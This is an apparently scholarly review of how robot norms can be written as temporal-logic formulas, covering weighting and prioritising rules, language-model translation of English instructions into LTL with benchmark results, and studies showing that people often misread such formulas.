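**Thresholds.** A hospital might require 95% of samples to arrive cold and not care about doing better. If a cold sample is worth a and a warm one b, a policy that succeeds with probability p has expected value pa + (1 − p)b. This is a straight line in p, so it cannot rise until 95% and then stay flat. Applying a function to the expected value solves this, because the function can return 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

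**Strict priorities.** The norms-first approach ranks policies by their probability of complying and uses reward only to break ties. No single numerical score can represent this ranking if both quantities can take any value between 0 and 1. For each compliance probability p, the scores would span an interval from the lowest-reward policy to the highest. The intervals for different values of p could not overlap, and each would contain at least one rational number. But there are more values of p than rational numbers, so no such score exists. The ranking can still be represented by keeping the two quantities separate and comparing compliance first, then reward.

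A large enough penalty can still rank the right policy first, as in Neufeld and colleagues' merchant game, when only finitely many policies are candidates for that position. But the penalty can't reproduce the full ranking of the other policies.

These preferences also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice under risk (1944). The threshold violates independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change which is better. Strict priority violates continuity, because no gain in reward compensates for the smallest loss of compliance. Subramani and colleagues point out that anyone who accepts the axioms might see little reason to go beyond scores for trajectories. I think the hospital's threshold is reasonable enough to count against applying the axioms everywhere.

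### How far the comparison carries

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. They identify five formalisms, including LTL, reward machines and limit-average rewards, that can each express a ranking the other four cannot. They advise choosing a formalism to suit the task. Several assumptions limit what an expert with a set of rules can conclude from these results.

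The comparison covers only stationary policies, because common learning algorithms produce them. This leaves out many of the policies needed to satisfy temporal constraints such as the ward rule. The negative results still hold for policies with memory, since a ranking that a formalism can't express doesn't become expressible when there are more policies to rank. Some of the positive results fail when policies with memory are included. For example, one formalism near the top of the hierarchy ranks policies by how often they make each transition, with later transitions counting for less. It can express every reward-machine ranking of stationary policies, but not every such ranking of policies with memory.

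The comparison also allows each formalism to use a different objective for every environment. A designer could therefore rewrite the reward for each new floor plan, and rewards would count as no less expressive. Littman and colleagues argued for LTL on the grounds that a formula can stay the same when the environment changes, which the comparison doesn't test.

Subramani and colleagues also assume an ideal vocabulary for LTL, in which every transition is an atomic proposition, whereas a real robot can use only the propositions its detectors can evaluate. Their comparison requires full rankings of policies, although an expert may care only about which policy is best. They defend this requirement by arguing that training often falls short of the best policy, so the order of the others affects what the agent learns.

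### Ranking several formulas

Several formulas together can sort runs into more than the two grades that a single formula allows. In the lobby, "always against the wall" and "never in the doorway" are enough to rank the three policies. Waiting against the wall satisfies both formulas, waiting in the middle satisfies only the second, and waiting in the doorway satisfies neither.

Son and Pontelli (2005), in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, developed a language for expressing preferences between plans. They start from the problem that a goal often leaves too many plans to choose from. A trip with three legs and ten ways to travel each leg has 1,000 possible plans, including walking the whole way. Adding the traveller's preferences to the goal would be too strict. Someone who prefers to take a taxi to the airport should still drive if there are no taxis, but no plan could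 then achieve a goal that included taking one.

The basic unit of the language is a desire, which is a temporal formula over a finite trajectory. Desires can refer to conditions, actions and the final state, using the operators next, always, until and eventually. For example, a user can ask never to call a taxi, which is a desire about actions, or ask that no taxi ever be available at home, which is about states. A plan that satisfies a desire is better than one that doesn't. Users can rank several desires, even conflicting ones, and combine rankings that concern different things, such as cost and speed.

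### Two rules that cannot both hold

*What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (Rahmani and O'Kane, 2020) combines one mission that the robot must complete with a ranked list of soft constraints that it may break if necessary. The mission and the constraints are all LTL formulas. With n soft constraints, breaking the one at rank i adds a penalty of nⁿ⁻ⁱ, and the planner searches for the run that completes the mission with the lowest total penalty.

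In their hospital example, a robot must keep delivering first aid items to the emergency and primary care departments, keep delivering medicine to the pharmacy, and keep reporting for maintenance. It also has four soft constraints:

| Rank | Soft constraint | Cost of breaking it | In the plan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alternate first aid deliveries between the two departments | 64 | holds |
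| 2 | After picking up first aid, supply emergency before primary care | 16 | broken |
| 3 | Never carry first aid and medicine together | 4 | holds |
| 4 | Always take both when leaving the warehouse | 1 | broken |

Constraint 3 bans carrying both kinds of item together, and constraint 4 requires the robot to leave the warehouse with both. The mission keeps sending the robot to the warehouse, so it must break one of them. Breaking constraint 4 is the lesser violation, so the robot carries one kind of item at a time. If the expert swapped the two constraints, breaking the ban on mixed loads would be the lesser violation.

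Constraint 2 fails because its formula is stricter than the English sentence. Each time the robot carries first aid through the space that links the departments, the formula bars it from primary care until it next visits emergency. In the plan that the program found, the robot always passes through that space immediately before it delivers to primary care. If there is no other way in, no plan can complete the mission and satisfy the formula, even one that supplies emergency first on every trip. The expert would see the plan break a low-priority rule and might not realise that the translation was at fault.

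The penalties guarantee strict priority between runs. Breaking constraint 1 adds 64, while breaking the other three adds 21 altogether, so the planner never breaks a higher-ranked constraint to satisfy lower-ranked ones. A single number can represent strict priorities here because four constraints have only 16 combinations of satisfied and broken, and the impossibility proof requires a continuous range.

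Rahmani and O'Kane's other example has a robot entertainer that visits two common rooms in a retirement home. Its top two soft constraints are to make balloon animals in room 2 after making them in room 1, and to keep performing both its acts, balloon animals and juggling, in room 1. To satisfy both, it has to make balloon animals in room 2, which the third constraint forbids, so it has to break the third. No two of these constraints conflict directly, so an expert who checked them in pairs could miss the problem.

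Trying a different order of constraints takes little time once the first plan has been found. The first plan took about 22 seconds, mostly to build the combined automaton for the environment and the formulas. When the last two constraints were swapped, the program reused the automaton and found a new plan in 0.02 seconds. An expert could therefore compare the behaviour that several orders produce. Finding the shortest plan with the lowest cost is much harder, and in the hospital example an exhaustive search for it did not finish in 15 hours.

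This method still doesn't account for how often a robot violates a formula. Each formula either holds for the whole run or doesn't, so a robot that carries a mixed load once receives the same penalty of 4 as one that does so on every trip.

### Outcomes that an expert won't rank

A ranked list requires the expert to compare all the options. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) explain in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* that people sometimes can't do this, either because they have too little time or information or because the options have no common measure, as when someone has to weigh harm to one person against saving several others.

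Their example is a gardener called Bob, whose robot pollinates flowers on a limited battery. Tulips have the shortest lives, so Bob distinguishes four outcomes, each of which is a formula in finite-trace LTL:

- p₁: tulips first, then at least one other kind;
- p₂: two kinds, but not tulips first;
- p₃: tulips only;
- p₄: only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

Bob thinks policy p₁ is best and p₄ is worst, but he doesn't rank p₂ against p₃. His preferences form a partial order, which Subramani and colleagues' comparison excludes because all 17 formalisms it covers rank every pair of policies.

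Weather and a passing bird make the outcome uncertain, so the planner has to compare probabilities of outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues use three methods from order theory, each of which compares policies on certain sets of outcomes. One policy beats another if it is at least as likely to end in every one of these sets and more likely to end in at least one. The strong order uses every set that contains every outcome better than one of its members. The weak order uses, for each outcome, the set of outcomes at least as good as it. The weak* order uses, for each outcome, the set of all outcomes except that one and those worse than it.

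The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a bold policy is equally likely to give p₁ or p₄, and a cautious policy is equally likely to give p₂ or p₃.

| Set of outcomes | Bold policy | Cautious policy | Orders that list this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.5 | 0 | strong, weak |
| p₁ or p₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three |
| p₁ or p₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three |
| p₁, p₂ or p₃ | 0.5 | 1 | strong, weak* |

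The bold policy wins under the weak order, the cautious policy wins under the weak* order, and neither wins under the strong order. Bob's ranking doesn't determine which order is right, because it doesn't include his attitude to risk. Whoever picks the order is choosing that attitude for him, perhaps without realising it.

The planner treats the probability of ending in each listed set as a separate objective and looks for policies that no other policy beats. This avoids inventing a ranking that Bob doesn't have, but there may be many such policies, and he still has to choose one.

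### Norm conflict when outcomes are uncertain

According to *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018), an agent has a norm conflict when it has no chance of obeying all its norms. Maximising the probability of obeying them all then gives no guidance, because that probability is 0 under every policy. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the agent suspend a norm for a step, so that the norm's monitor ignores that step. Each suspension incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight, discounted for later steps. The violation cost of a run is the smallest total penalty for suspensions that make the remaining steps comply. Unlike in Rahmani and O'Kane's method, this total depends on how long a violation lasts, so if the hospital robot's box is warm for three steps, the robot is penalised for all three.

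They tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

- keep all rooms clean (weight 1);
- don't interrupt people who are talking (weight 5);
- don't get damaged (weight 200);
- don't injure people or let them get injured (weight 40,000).

The discount factor is 0.99. The robot can never satisfy the cleaning norm permanently, because a person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It therefore suspends the norm now and then to recharge, which is better than running flat and never cleaning again. Three other situations involve harder choices:

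| Situation | Cost of leaving the mess | Cost of vacuuming it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries in three steps | 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 | 200 | Waits |
| Broken glass, with a 12.5% chance per step that a person walks in | at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 | 200 | Vacuums and gets damaged |
| Broken glass, when the robot can warn a person who is on the phone | 3.96 for the likely interruption + 100 for a permanently dirty floor = 103.96 | 200 | Warns the person and leaves the glass |

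These choices look sensible, but the last depends heavily on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanently dirty floor has a cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With 0.999, the cost would be 1,000, and the robot would damage itself to clean up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They considered averaging the cost over an infinite run, but temporary violations would then have zero cost. Limit-average reward has the same weakness.

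Counting steps can also give strange results for temporal norms. Suppose the hospital robot spends one step in ward A, goes straight to ward B without disinfecting and stays there for five steps. Ignoring either the one step in ward A or the five steps in ward B would make the run comply. The penalty is the smaller count, so it stays at one step however long the robot spends among the patients in ward B. An expert who thinks the risk grows with every minute there would need a different formula, such as one with a proposition for "in ward B and contaminated".

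The method also takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of norms, and it requires all transition probabilities in advance.

### What weights give up

Weights turn rules back into penalties. For a rule like G ¬*fallen*, penalizing each suspended step is the same as applying a fixed penalty at each step after a fall, which is an ordinary Markov reward. This removes the jump at the staircase. With a weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that goes over the edge with probability 0.001 at each step has an expected penalty of about 9, and one that goes over immediately has a penalty of 99. Under the formula alone, both policies scored 0.

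Very large weights only approximate strict priorities. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's example, a certain and immediate injury has a penalty of 40,000, which outweighs the penalty for breaking all three lesser norms for ever, 206/(1 − 0.99) = 20,600. But a 0.4% chance of injury has an expected penalty of only 160, so the robot would accept it to avoid certain damage to itself, which has a penalty of 200. It would also accept a certain injury more than 527 steps away, because discounting reduces the penalty to below 200.

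Rahmani and O'Kane's costs would have the same problem in an uncertain environment, though their planner doesn't cover that case. A 10% chance of breaking the top constraint would have an expected cost of 6.4, so the agent would choose it over certainly breaking the second, which has a cost of 16. Comparing the probabilities of violation in strict order of priority would prevent such trades but make the agent overcautious.

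So much of the criticism that supporters of written norms make of learned rewards also applies to weighted formulas. The advantage of weighted formulas is that each weight belongs to a named rule. Anyone can read that Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot counts one injury as equal to 200 steps of damage, object to that figure and change it. The weights alone aren't enough to predict the robot's behaviour, though, because its choice about the broken glass also depended on the discount factor.

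Weights also limit what can be traded off. Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent minimises violations first and pursues any other reward only among the policies that remain. With the learned reward function for the hospital robot, seven extra deliveries could make up for a ride in the public lift. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent they couldn't, unless somebody made delivering a weighted norm too, as Kasenberg and Scheutz did with cleaning. The expert controls which things can be traded off, but has to supply the weights or let a program infer them from behaviour.

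Not every rule needs a weight. The hospital could make the lift ban a hard constraint, as Rahmani and O'Kane do with the mission, and give weights only to the rules it is willing to let the agent break.

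## Whether natural language can be translated into the right formula

Suppose an expert tells the hospital robot: "Once you've been on ward A, keep out of the isolation unit until you've cleaned yourself." In this hospital the isolation unit is ward B, so the right translation is the ward rule. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the work into four steps:

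1. **Lifting** finds the phrases that refer to observable facts and replaces them with placeholders: "Once *p1*, keep out of *p2* until *p3*."
2. **Translation** turns the lifted sentence into a formula, G(*p1* → (¬*p2* W *p3*)).
3. **Grounding** replaces each placeholder with a proposition that the robot's detectors can evaluate. Here *p1* becomes *in_A*, *p2* becomes *in_B* and *p3* becomes *disinfect*.
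4. **Verification** checks the formula against a trace. It should hold on run 1, where the robot disinfects between the wards, and fail on run 2, where it disinfects too late.

Lifting makes translation easier because sentences on different subjects come out alike. An instruction to keep away from a boiler until the pressure drops has the same structure as the hospital instruction and needs the same formula. Grounding requires knowledge of the particular hospital, since the program has to work out that "the isolation unit" means *in_B*.

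A translation can meet three standards. It is well-formed if it obeys the grammar of LTL. It is equivalent to a reference formula, usually one that an annotator wrote, if exactly the same traces satisfy both, which a program can check by comparing automata. It is faithful if it expresses what the speaker meant, which equivalence doesn't guarantee because the reference may be wrong. Gopalan and colleagues' table, for instance, has ¬G *red* for "avoid the red room", so a program that wrote the correct G ¬*red* would be marked wrong. Published accuracy figures mostly measure equivalence to a reference, and some measure a weaker standard.

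### From hand-built grammars to language models

Dzifcak and co-workers built an early translator in 2009. According to Gopalan and colleagues, it used a grammar for part of English to produce formulas in CTL*, a more general logic than LTL, but people had to write the grammar by hand. In 2018, Gopalan's group instead trained a neural network on more than 700 commands. One part of the network processes the command, and another generates the formula one symbol at a time, choosing the most probable next symbol given the command and the symbols so far. Producing formulas that never appeared in training remained an open problem.

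Pairs of sentences and formulas are hard to collect because few annotators know the logic. Patel and colleagues instead used sentences paired with trajectories. Their network proposes formulas and receives a reward of 1 for each formula that holds on the demonstrated path, and 0 otherwise. It interpreted 76.9% of commands correctly on average, judged by the robot's path and final position. Many formulas hold on any one path, so a wrong formula can receive the full reward. For the instruction to go round the lake and then north to the intersection, F *intersection* receives the full reward even though it omits the lake. In 2020, Wang and colleagues also trained a parser on sentences and recorded behaviour, and their collection of commands, Navi, is now a common test set.

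Language models became the main approach in 2023. nl2spec prompts a model to translate a requirement piece by piece and lets the user correct each piece. In NL2TL, GPT-3.5 first lifts the sentence, which means replacing its specific propositions with placeholders. T5, a much smaller network trained on examples, then translates the result.

### Where the pipeline breaks

By 2025, translators often scored above 90% on the existing test sets. English and colleagues suspected these scores were inflated, because most tests skipped grounding or supplied the answer. They built VLTL-Bench to measure each step separately in three settings: a search-and-rescue mission, a set of traffic lights and a warehouse. They started with 43 templates, each pairing a lifted sentence with a formula, and filled them with actions and objects from each setting, described in varied words. Each sentence comes with the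 correct answer for every step, a trace that satisfies the formula and a trace that violates it.

The table gives the best result for each step, and for the whole pipeline with NL2TL as the translator.

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (overlap with the correct phrases) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translating lifted sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
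| Grounding, single propositions | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding, every proposition in the sentence | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Whole pipeline | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

The perfect translation scores are less impressive than they look because the thousands of lifted sentences come from only 43 templates. Grounding is much harder. The warehouse has 80 types of object, and a sentence may call a bench a "long chair". The best warehouse result came from a prompt that listed all the objects and actions. Without the list, the models had to guess proposition names from nine examples, and did worse.

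In the bottom row, the pipeline's scores for the traffic lights and the warehouse are higher than the share of sentences with every proposition grounded correctly, which could hardly happen if the score required the right formula. Nearly all the end-to-end scores are also identical to the scores on a weaker test of whether the formula holds on the good trace and fails on the bad one.

A wrong formula can pass that test. For example, ¬*in_B* W *disinfect* holds on run 1 and fails on run 2, as the ward rule does. But it omits the condition about ward A and no longer applies after the first disinfection. English and colleagues suggest that checking sample traces could replace comparison with a reference formula, but two traces are too few for that. If the bottom row does report the trace test, the 46 to 60% is an upper bound on accuracy, because every correct formula passes and so do some incorrect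 ones.

### What stronger models score

The language models in these tests (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini) were small even for 2025. In November 2026, Schön and colleagues reported results for two much stronger models on three other test sets. "Open APs" has 678 instructions for a robot that visits numbered places and moves objects. "Unseen Patterns" has 1,992 sentences about five colours, with nested formulas whose structure doesn't occur in the training data. "Mine Rover" has 599 commands for a vehicle that inspects a mine. A translation counts as correct only if it is equivalent to the reference formula.

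| Translator | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' classifiers | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model with extra training | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Best small language model without it | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |

The two large models, each run once, translate most ordinary commands correctly but get about a quarter of the nested ones wrong. Some of the errors come from typos and inconsistent names in the data, which left a proposition needed for the reference formula off the candidate list in about 2% of the Open APs instructions.

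These results provide little evidence about grounding, because every translator received the candidate propositions along with the instruction, and matching "street 5" to *street_5* is far easier than matching "long chair" to *bench*. Stronger models may well be better at the warehouse task too, but scores on these three sets can't show that.

### Guaranteeing the grammar

A language model can write a formula with unbalanced brackets or a missing operand. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GraFT that uses this method. Before generating each symbol, GraFT works out which symbols the grammar allows and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This leaves at most 20 options from a vocabulary of about 32,000. GraFT applies the same restriction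 during training, so the network doesn't have to learn to avoid symbols that could never be correct.

GraFT also changes the lifting step, using a network that labels each word with a number. Words outside any proposition get 0, and phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "the asset" and "it", share a number. When GPT-4o did the lifting in one example, it rewrote the sentence and dropped the word "eventually", which the formula needed.

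With 2,000 training examples, GraFT scored between 99.1% and 99.9% on three older test sets, and the better version of NL2TL scored between 90.0% and 98.2%. But these sets are repetitive. One of them, Navi, has 7,079 sentences that share 142 formulas. When trained only on the other two sets, GraFT had an accuracy of 21.2% on Navi, compared with 14.6% for NL2TL. The grammar helps a little with unfamiliar sentences, but it doesn't determine which formula has the right meaning, because G ¬*red* and ¬G *red* are both grammatical.

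Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, measured how far form and meaning can come apart. Their system, LTLGuard, combines several aids for models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. They switched the aids on and off for a set of 70 requirements. The results for Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, were:

| Set-up | Well-formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
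| Model alone | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| Grammar in the prompt and constrained decoding | 85.7% | 27.1% |
| The same, with similar examples added | 92.8% | 67.1% |

LTLGuard's grammar made far more of the formulas well-formed, but slightly fewer were correct. Most of the improvement in meaning came from the examples LTLGuard adds to the prompt. It selects them from a library of 137 lifted sentences paired with their formulas, choosing those most similar to the sentence being translated.

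A library of example translations helps most when it contains examples with the same template as the sentence being translated. On 36 hard sentences from the nl2spec project, the best version of LTLGuard scored 75.0%, but its score fell to 50.0% when Andresel and colleagues removed the library examples that shared a template with a test sentence. On the same sentences, nl2spec with OpenAI's Codex model scored 44.4% unaided and 86.1% after users corrected its partial translations, so human help made a bigger difference than any of the automatic aids.

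Schön and colleagues guarantee the grammar differently, by using a classifier instead of generating text. For simple commands, the classifier answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must visit somewhere, whether it must avoid somewhere, and which places these are. An ordinary program then assembles the formula from the answers. For nested sentences, the classifier builds the formula from the outside in, choosing one operator or proposition for each open position. A wrong choice in an outer position carries over to everything inside it.

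The classifier has about 421 million parameters. It translates a simple command in about 0.06 seconds on an old laptop and in about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so a robot can run it without a network connection. It equals or beats the small language models but does worse than the large ones, as the earlier table shows.

A fixed list of questions limits what the classifier can express. If the speaker's meaning lies outside the list, the classifier still produces a well-formed formula, but the formula is wrong and there is no error message. The list also fixes the meaning of ambiguous words in advance. Its template for "stay out until" uses the strong until, so every user gets that reading.

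### Looking for formulas that are wrong

A solver can catch some mistakes that the grammar allows. LTLGuard passes the formulas to the solver, which searches for a trace that satisfies all of them and, if there is none, reports which ones conflict. The solver found the conflict when Andresel and colleagues tried three contradictory requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made.

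They then reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted". The model mistranslated it as G ¬*request*, which means that nobody ever makes a request. The formulas still conflicted, but now because of the third requirement, so someone who read the solver's explanation could spot the mistranslation. With the wording "requests are never granted", one version of LTLGuard joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which removed the contradiction and left the solver with no conflict to report. A consistency check also misses any wrong formula that is compatible with the rest. For example, the hospital robot could satisfy a mistranslated ward rule together with the other three formulas.

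*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compares several translations of the same sentence. Its system prompts two language models for two formulas each, converts the formulas into automata, and computes traces that some candidates accept and others reject. Suppose one candidate for the ward rule uses the weak until and another the strong until. Run 3, which skips ward B, satisfies only the first. The system prompts a language model to judge whether a run like this obeys the English sentence, on the idea that this is easier than writing a formula. The translators can then use the answer to revise their formulas.

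On two sets of unambiguous sentences, NeuroSTAR scored 96.4% and 100%, which was 8 and 18 percentage points higher than AdaRule, an earlier system. But the same language models averaged 93.4% and 97.4% with only five examples in the prompt, so comparing traces added only about three points. Comparing traces also can't detect a mistake that all the candidates share, because no trace distinguishes them. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because they found that the models were all correct much more often than they were all wrong.

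The second test of NeuroSTAR was harder. It used 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws, averaging 273 words each, whereas sentences in a standard set of robot instructions average nine. The four initial candidate formulas were all equivalent for 86.7% of the robot instructions but for only 25.0% of the laws. After several rounds of revision, NeuroSTAR produced a final formula for 107 of the 108 sections, though one of those formulas was trivially true.

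The laws have no reference formulas, so for each remaining formula, people judged whether one trace that violated it also broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 laws, or about 84%. This test is lenient because a formula can pass while covering only part of the law. If a law forbids ten things and the formula forbids only one of them, any violation of the formula still breaks the law. The test also didn't cover grounding, since a language model generated the 352 propositions from the text of the laws and no car had to detect them.

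### Sentences with more than one meaning

A translation can differ from its reference formula without either being wrong, because some sentences are ambiguous. Saha and colleagues audited four test sets before using them and removed 60 sentences from two of them, about 31%, because two reasonable readings led to different formulas. One sentence tells a robot to go first to one place, then proceed to another and stay there. The reference formula allows the robot to visit the second place before the first, but Saha and colleagues argue that the word "first" suggests it should not. On one of the two sets, NeuroSTAR's score rose from 75.8% to 100% after the removal. AdaRule had scored higher than NeuroSTAR on the original set, probably because AdaRule had learned the annotators' habits from the training examples.

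Andresel and colleagues found that the stored examples could also affect how an ambiguous sentence was translated. For "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the reference formula applies when at least one of *a* and *b* is false. LTLGuard produced that formula when its library contained a near-identical example, but otherwise produced one that applies only when both are false, which is at least as natural a reading. When the researchers changed the formula stored with the example, the translation changed to match. An organisation could use this to set its own conventions, but an error in the library would also spread to translations.

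Another option is to keep every reading. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related logic that puts time limits on the operators. One of its examples is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A," which could mean that the robot must avoid A only if it heads for C, or that it must avoid A whichever place it heads for. The paper's program keeps up to 40 grammatical analyses of the sentence, converts each into a formula, merges the duplicates and ranks the rest.

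The program returned both readings of this sentence, scoring the first 0.68 and the second 0.32. It found every expected reading of the 12 test sentences, though the researchers chose these sentences themselves, and they all follow a few patterns. ChatGPT found 11 of the 14 readings when prompted to list those of the five ambiguous sentences.

The scores reflect how English sentences are usually built, which is a poor guide to what a safety-conscious speaker wants. When the instruction is to reach B and then C while avoiding A, the program gives 99% to the reading in which the robot must avoid A only between B and C. A speaker who thinks A is dangerous probably wants the robot to avoid it for the whole trip. In the example with "or", a robot that avoids A throughout satisfies both readings, so it can do that whenever such a route exists. In other cases, someone has to ask the speaker which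 reading they meant.

According to English and colleagues, ConformalNL2LTL, a system from 2025, asks a language model a series of questions and builds the formula from the answers. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for keeping the error rate below a level the user sets, and asks a person when confidence in an answer falls below the user's threshold. Guarantees of this type depend on new sentences resembling the ones used to calibrate the method. Low confidence is also an imperfect sign of ambiguity, since a program that relied on scores like the 99% above would go ahead without asking.

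### From the formula to the robot

A translation can be useful to a robot even if it isn't perfect. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues tested this with a system called LIMP in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024). GPT-4 translates an instruction into a formula whose propositions describe objects and their surroundings, such as the robot being near the whiteboard in front of the green toy. A vision model then looks for these objects in images the robot has already taken of the building, and geometric checks pick out the right whiteboard. LIMP can therefore ground the formula without a prepared list of places. A planner then converts the formula into an automaton and works out a route.

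Quartey and colleagues compared LIMP with two systems that do not use a formula. In one, a language model plans the steps directly, and in the other it writes program code. Both used the same version of GPT-4 and had LIMP's tools for finding objects and planning routes. A plan counted as successful if it satisfied every constraint in the instruction.

| Instructions | LIMP | Direct planner | Code writer |
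|---|---|---|---|
| 39 with temporal and spatial constraints | 79% | 38% | 38% |
| 37 with complex temporal constraints | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| 24 with detailed descriptions of objects | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| 25 with complex language | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| 25 with simple, structured phrasing | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula helped most when the order of events mattered. The other two systems were good at listing subgoals but often broke a constraint on the way. The direct planner did better than LIMP on instructions with complex language. All three systems relied on a 2023 model, so the gap may differ with current models.

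These scores measure plans, and a faulty formula can still produce a good plan. In one of LIMP's examples, the robot has to take a toy to a whiteboard and watch out for another robot. The first version of the formula is F(*toy* ∧ F(*whiteboard* ∧ ¬*robot*)), and the final version treats the other robot in the same way. In ordinary LTL, this only requires the robot to be clear of the other one when it reaches the whiteboard. LIMP's planner treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle for the whole trip from the toy to the whiteboard, so the robot behaves as the speaker intended. A different planner could satisfy the same formula and still drive the robot into the other one on the way.

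## Whether people can tell what a formula permits

Before a hospital relies on the ward rule, somebody should check that the formula expresses what the expert meant, especially if an error-prone translation program wrote it. Supporters of written norms assume that people can make this check. According to *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with explicit norms is explainable "in a strong sense" because it can point to the norm behind an action. Citing a norm helps only if the listener can work out what it permits, and few researchers have tested whether people can.

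### Judging rules for capture the flag

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check specifications for a blue team's movements in capture the flag, played on a grid. Blue wins by bringing a flag home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins (the specification is "valid"), some permitted plan loses, or no plan can satisfy it.

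The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that adds numbers and time bounds. For example, the formula G[0,30](*distance* > 1) requires a robot to stay more than one square from an opponent from step 0 to step 30.

Participants each judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half the specifications in the pool were valid.

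Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. Such a plan shows that blue can win, but a specification is valid only if it rules out every loss. A safety reviewer who makes this mistake will approve rules that permit accidents.

Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Cases showed the specification as a raw formula, an indented English version or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Neither did the length or nesting of the specifications, though none had more than 49 symbols.

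People who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) scored somewhat higher. But the 13 most familiar with them were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. A hospital couldn't use such a reviewer's confidence to decide which verdicts to double-check.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic specifications were interpretable. Three cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

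The game is a demanding test because a person can understand a rule perfectly and still overlook a route on the map. But a reviewer of a real robot also has to consider the rules and the surroundings together.

In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants draw example runs before answering. They had to draw three permitted runs that won before calling a specification valid, or one permitted run that lost before calling it invalid. For one group, the software rejected runs that broke the specification. Each of the 55 participants judged ten cases as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

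| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and the analysis leaves out eight people who gave up. This time, participants were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications. But drawing three winning runs is weak evidence of validity, because many invalid specifications also permit three winning runs. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and checking whether the rules would stop it from getting caught.

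### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied LTL itself, using short formulas and no map. The project began after two of them attended a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

In the first of the study's four rounds, 90 students wrote questions and answered each other's, which produced a list of likely misconceptions. The later rounds tested 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. These rounds had three tasks: deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula, describing a formula in English, and writing a formula for an English sentence.

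*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) adds over 3,000 responses, many of them about the finite-trace version, LTLf. The table combines the two studies.

| Group | Wrong descriptions of formulas | Wrong formulas for English sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
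| LTLf students, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| LTLf students, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of an LTLf research symposium | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| The same class, after a lecture and with harder questions | 39% | 63% |

The questions varied, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but every group found writing formulas harder than reading them. A reviewer who only has to read formulas therefore has the easier task. Researchers still misdescribed 15% to 20% of formulas only a few symbols long, though some of the symposium attendees were in a hurry. Judging a single trace was the easiest task in the 2024 study. The LTLf groups got 2% to 8% of these questions wrong, and the beginners got 20% to 27% wrong.

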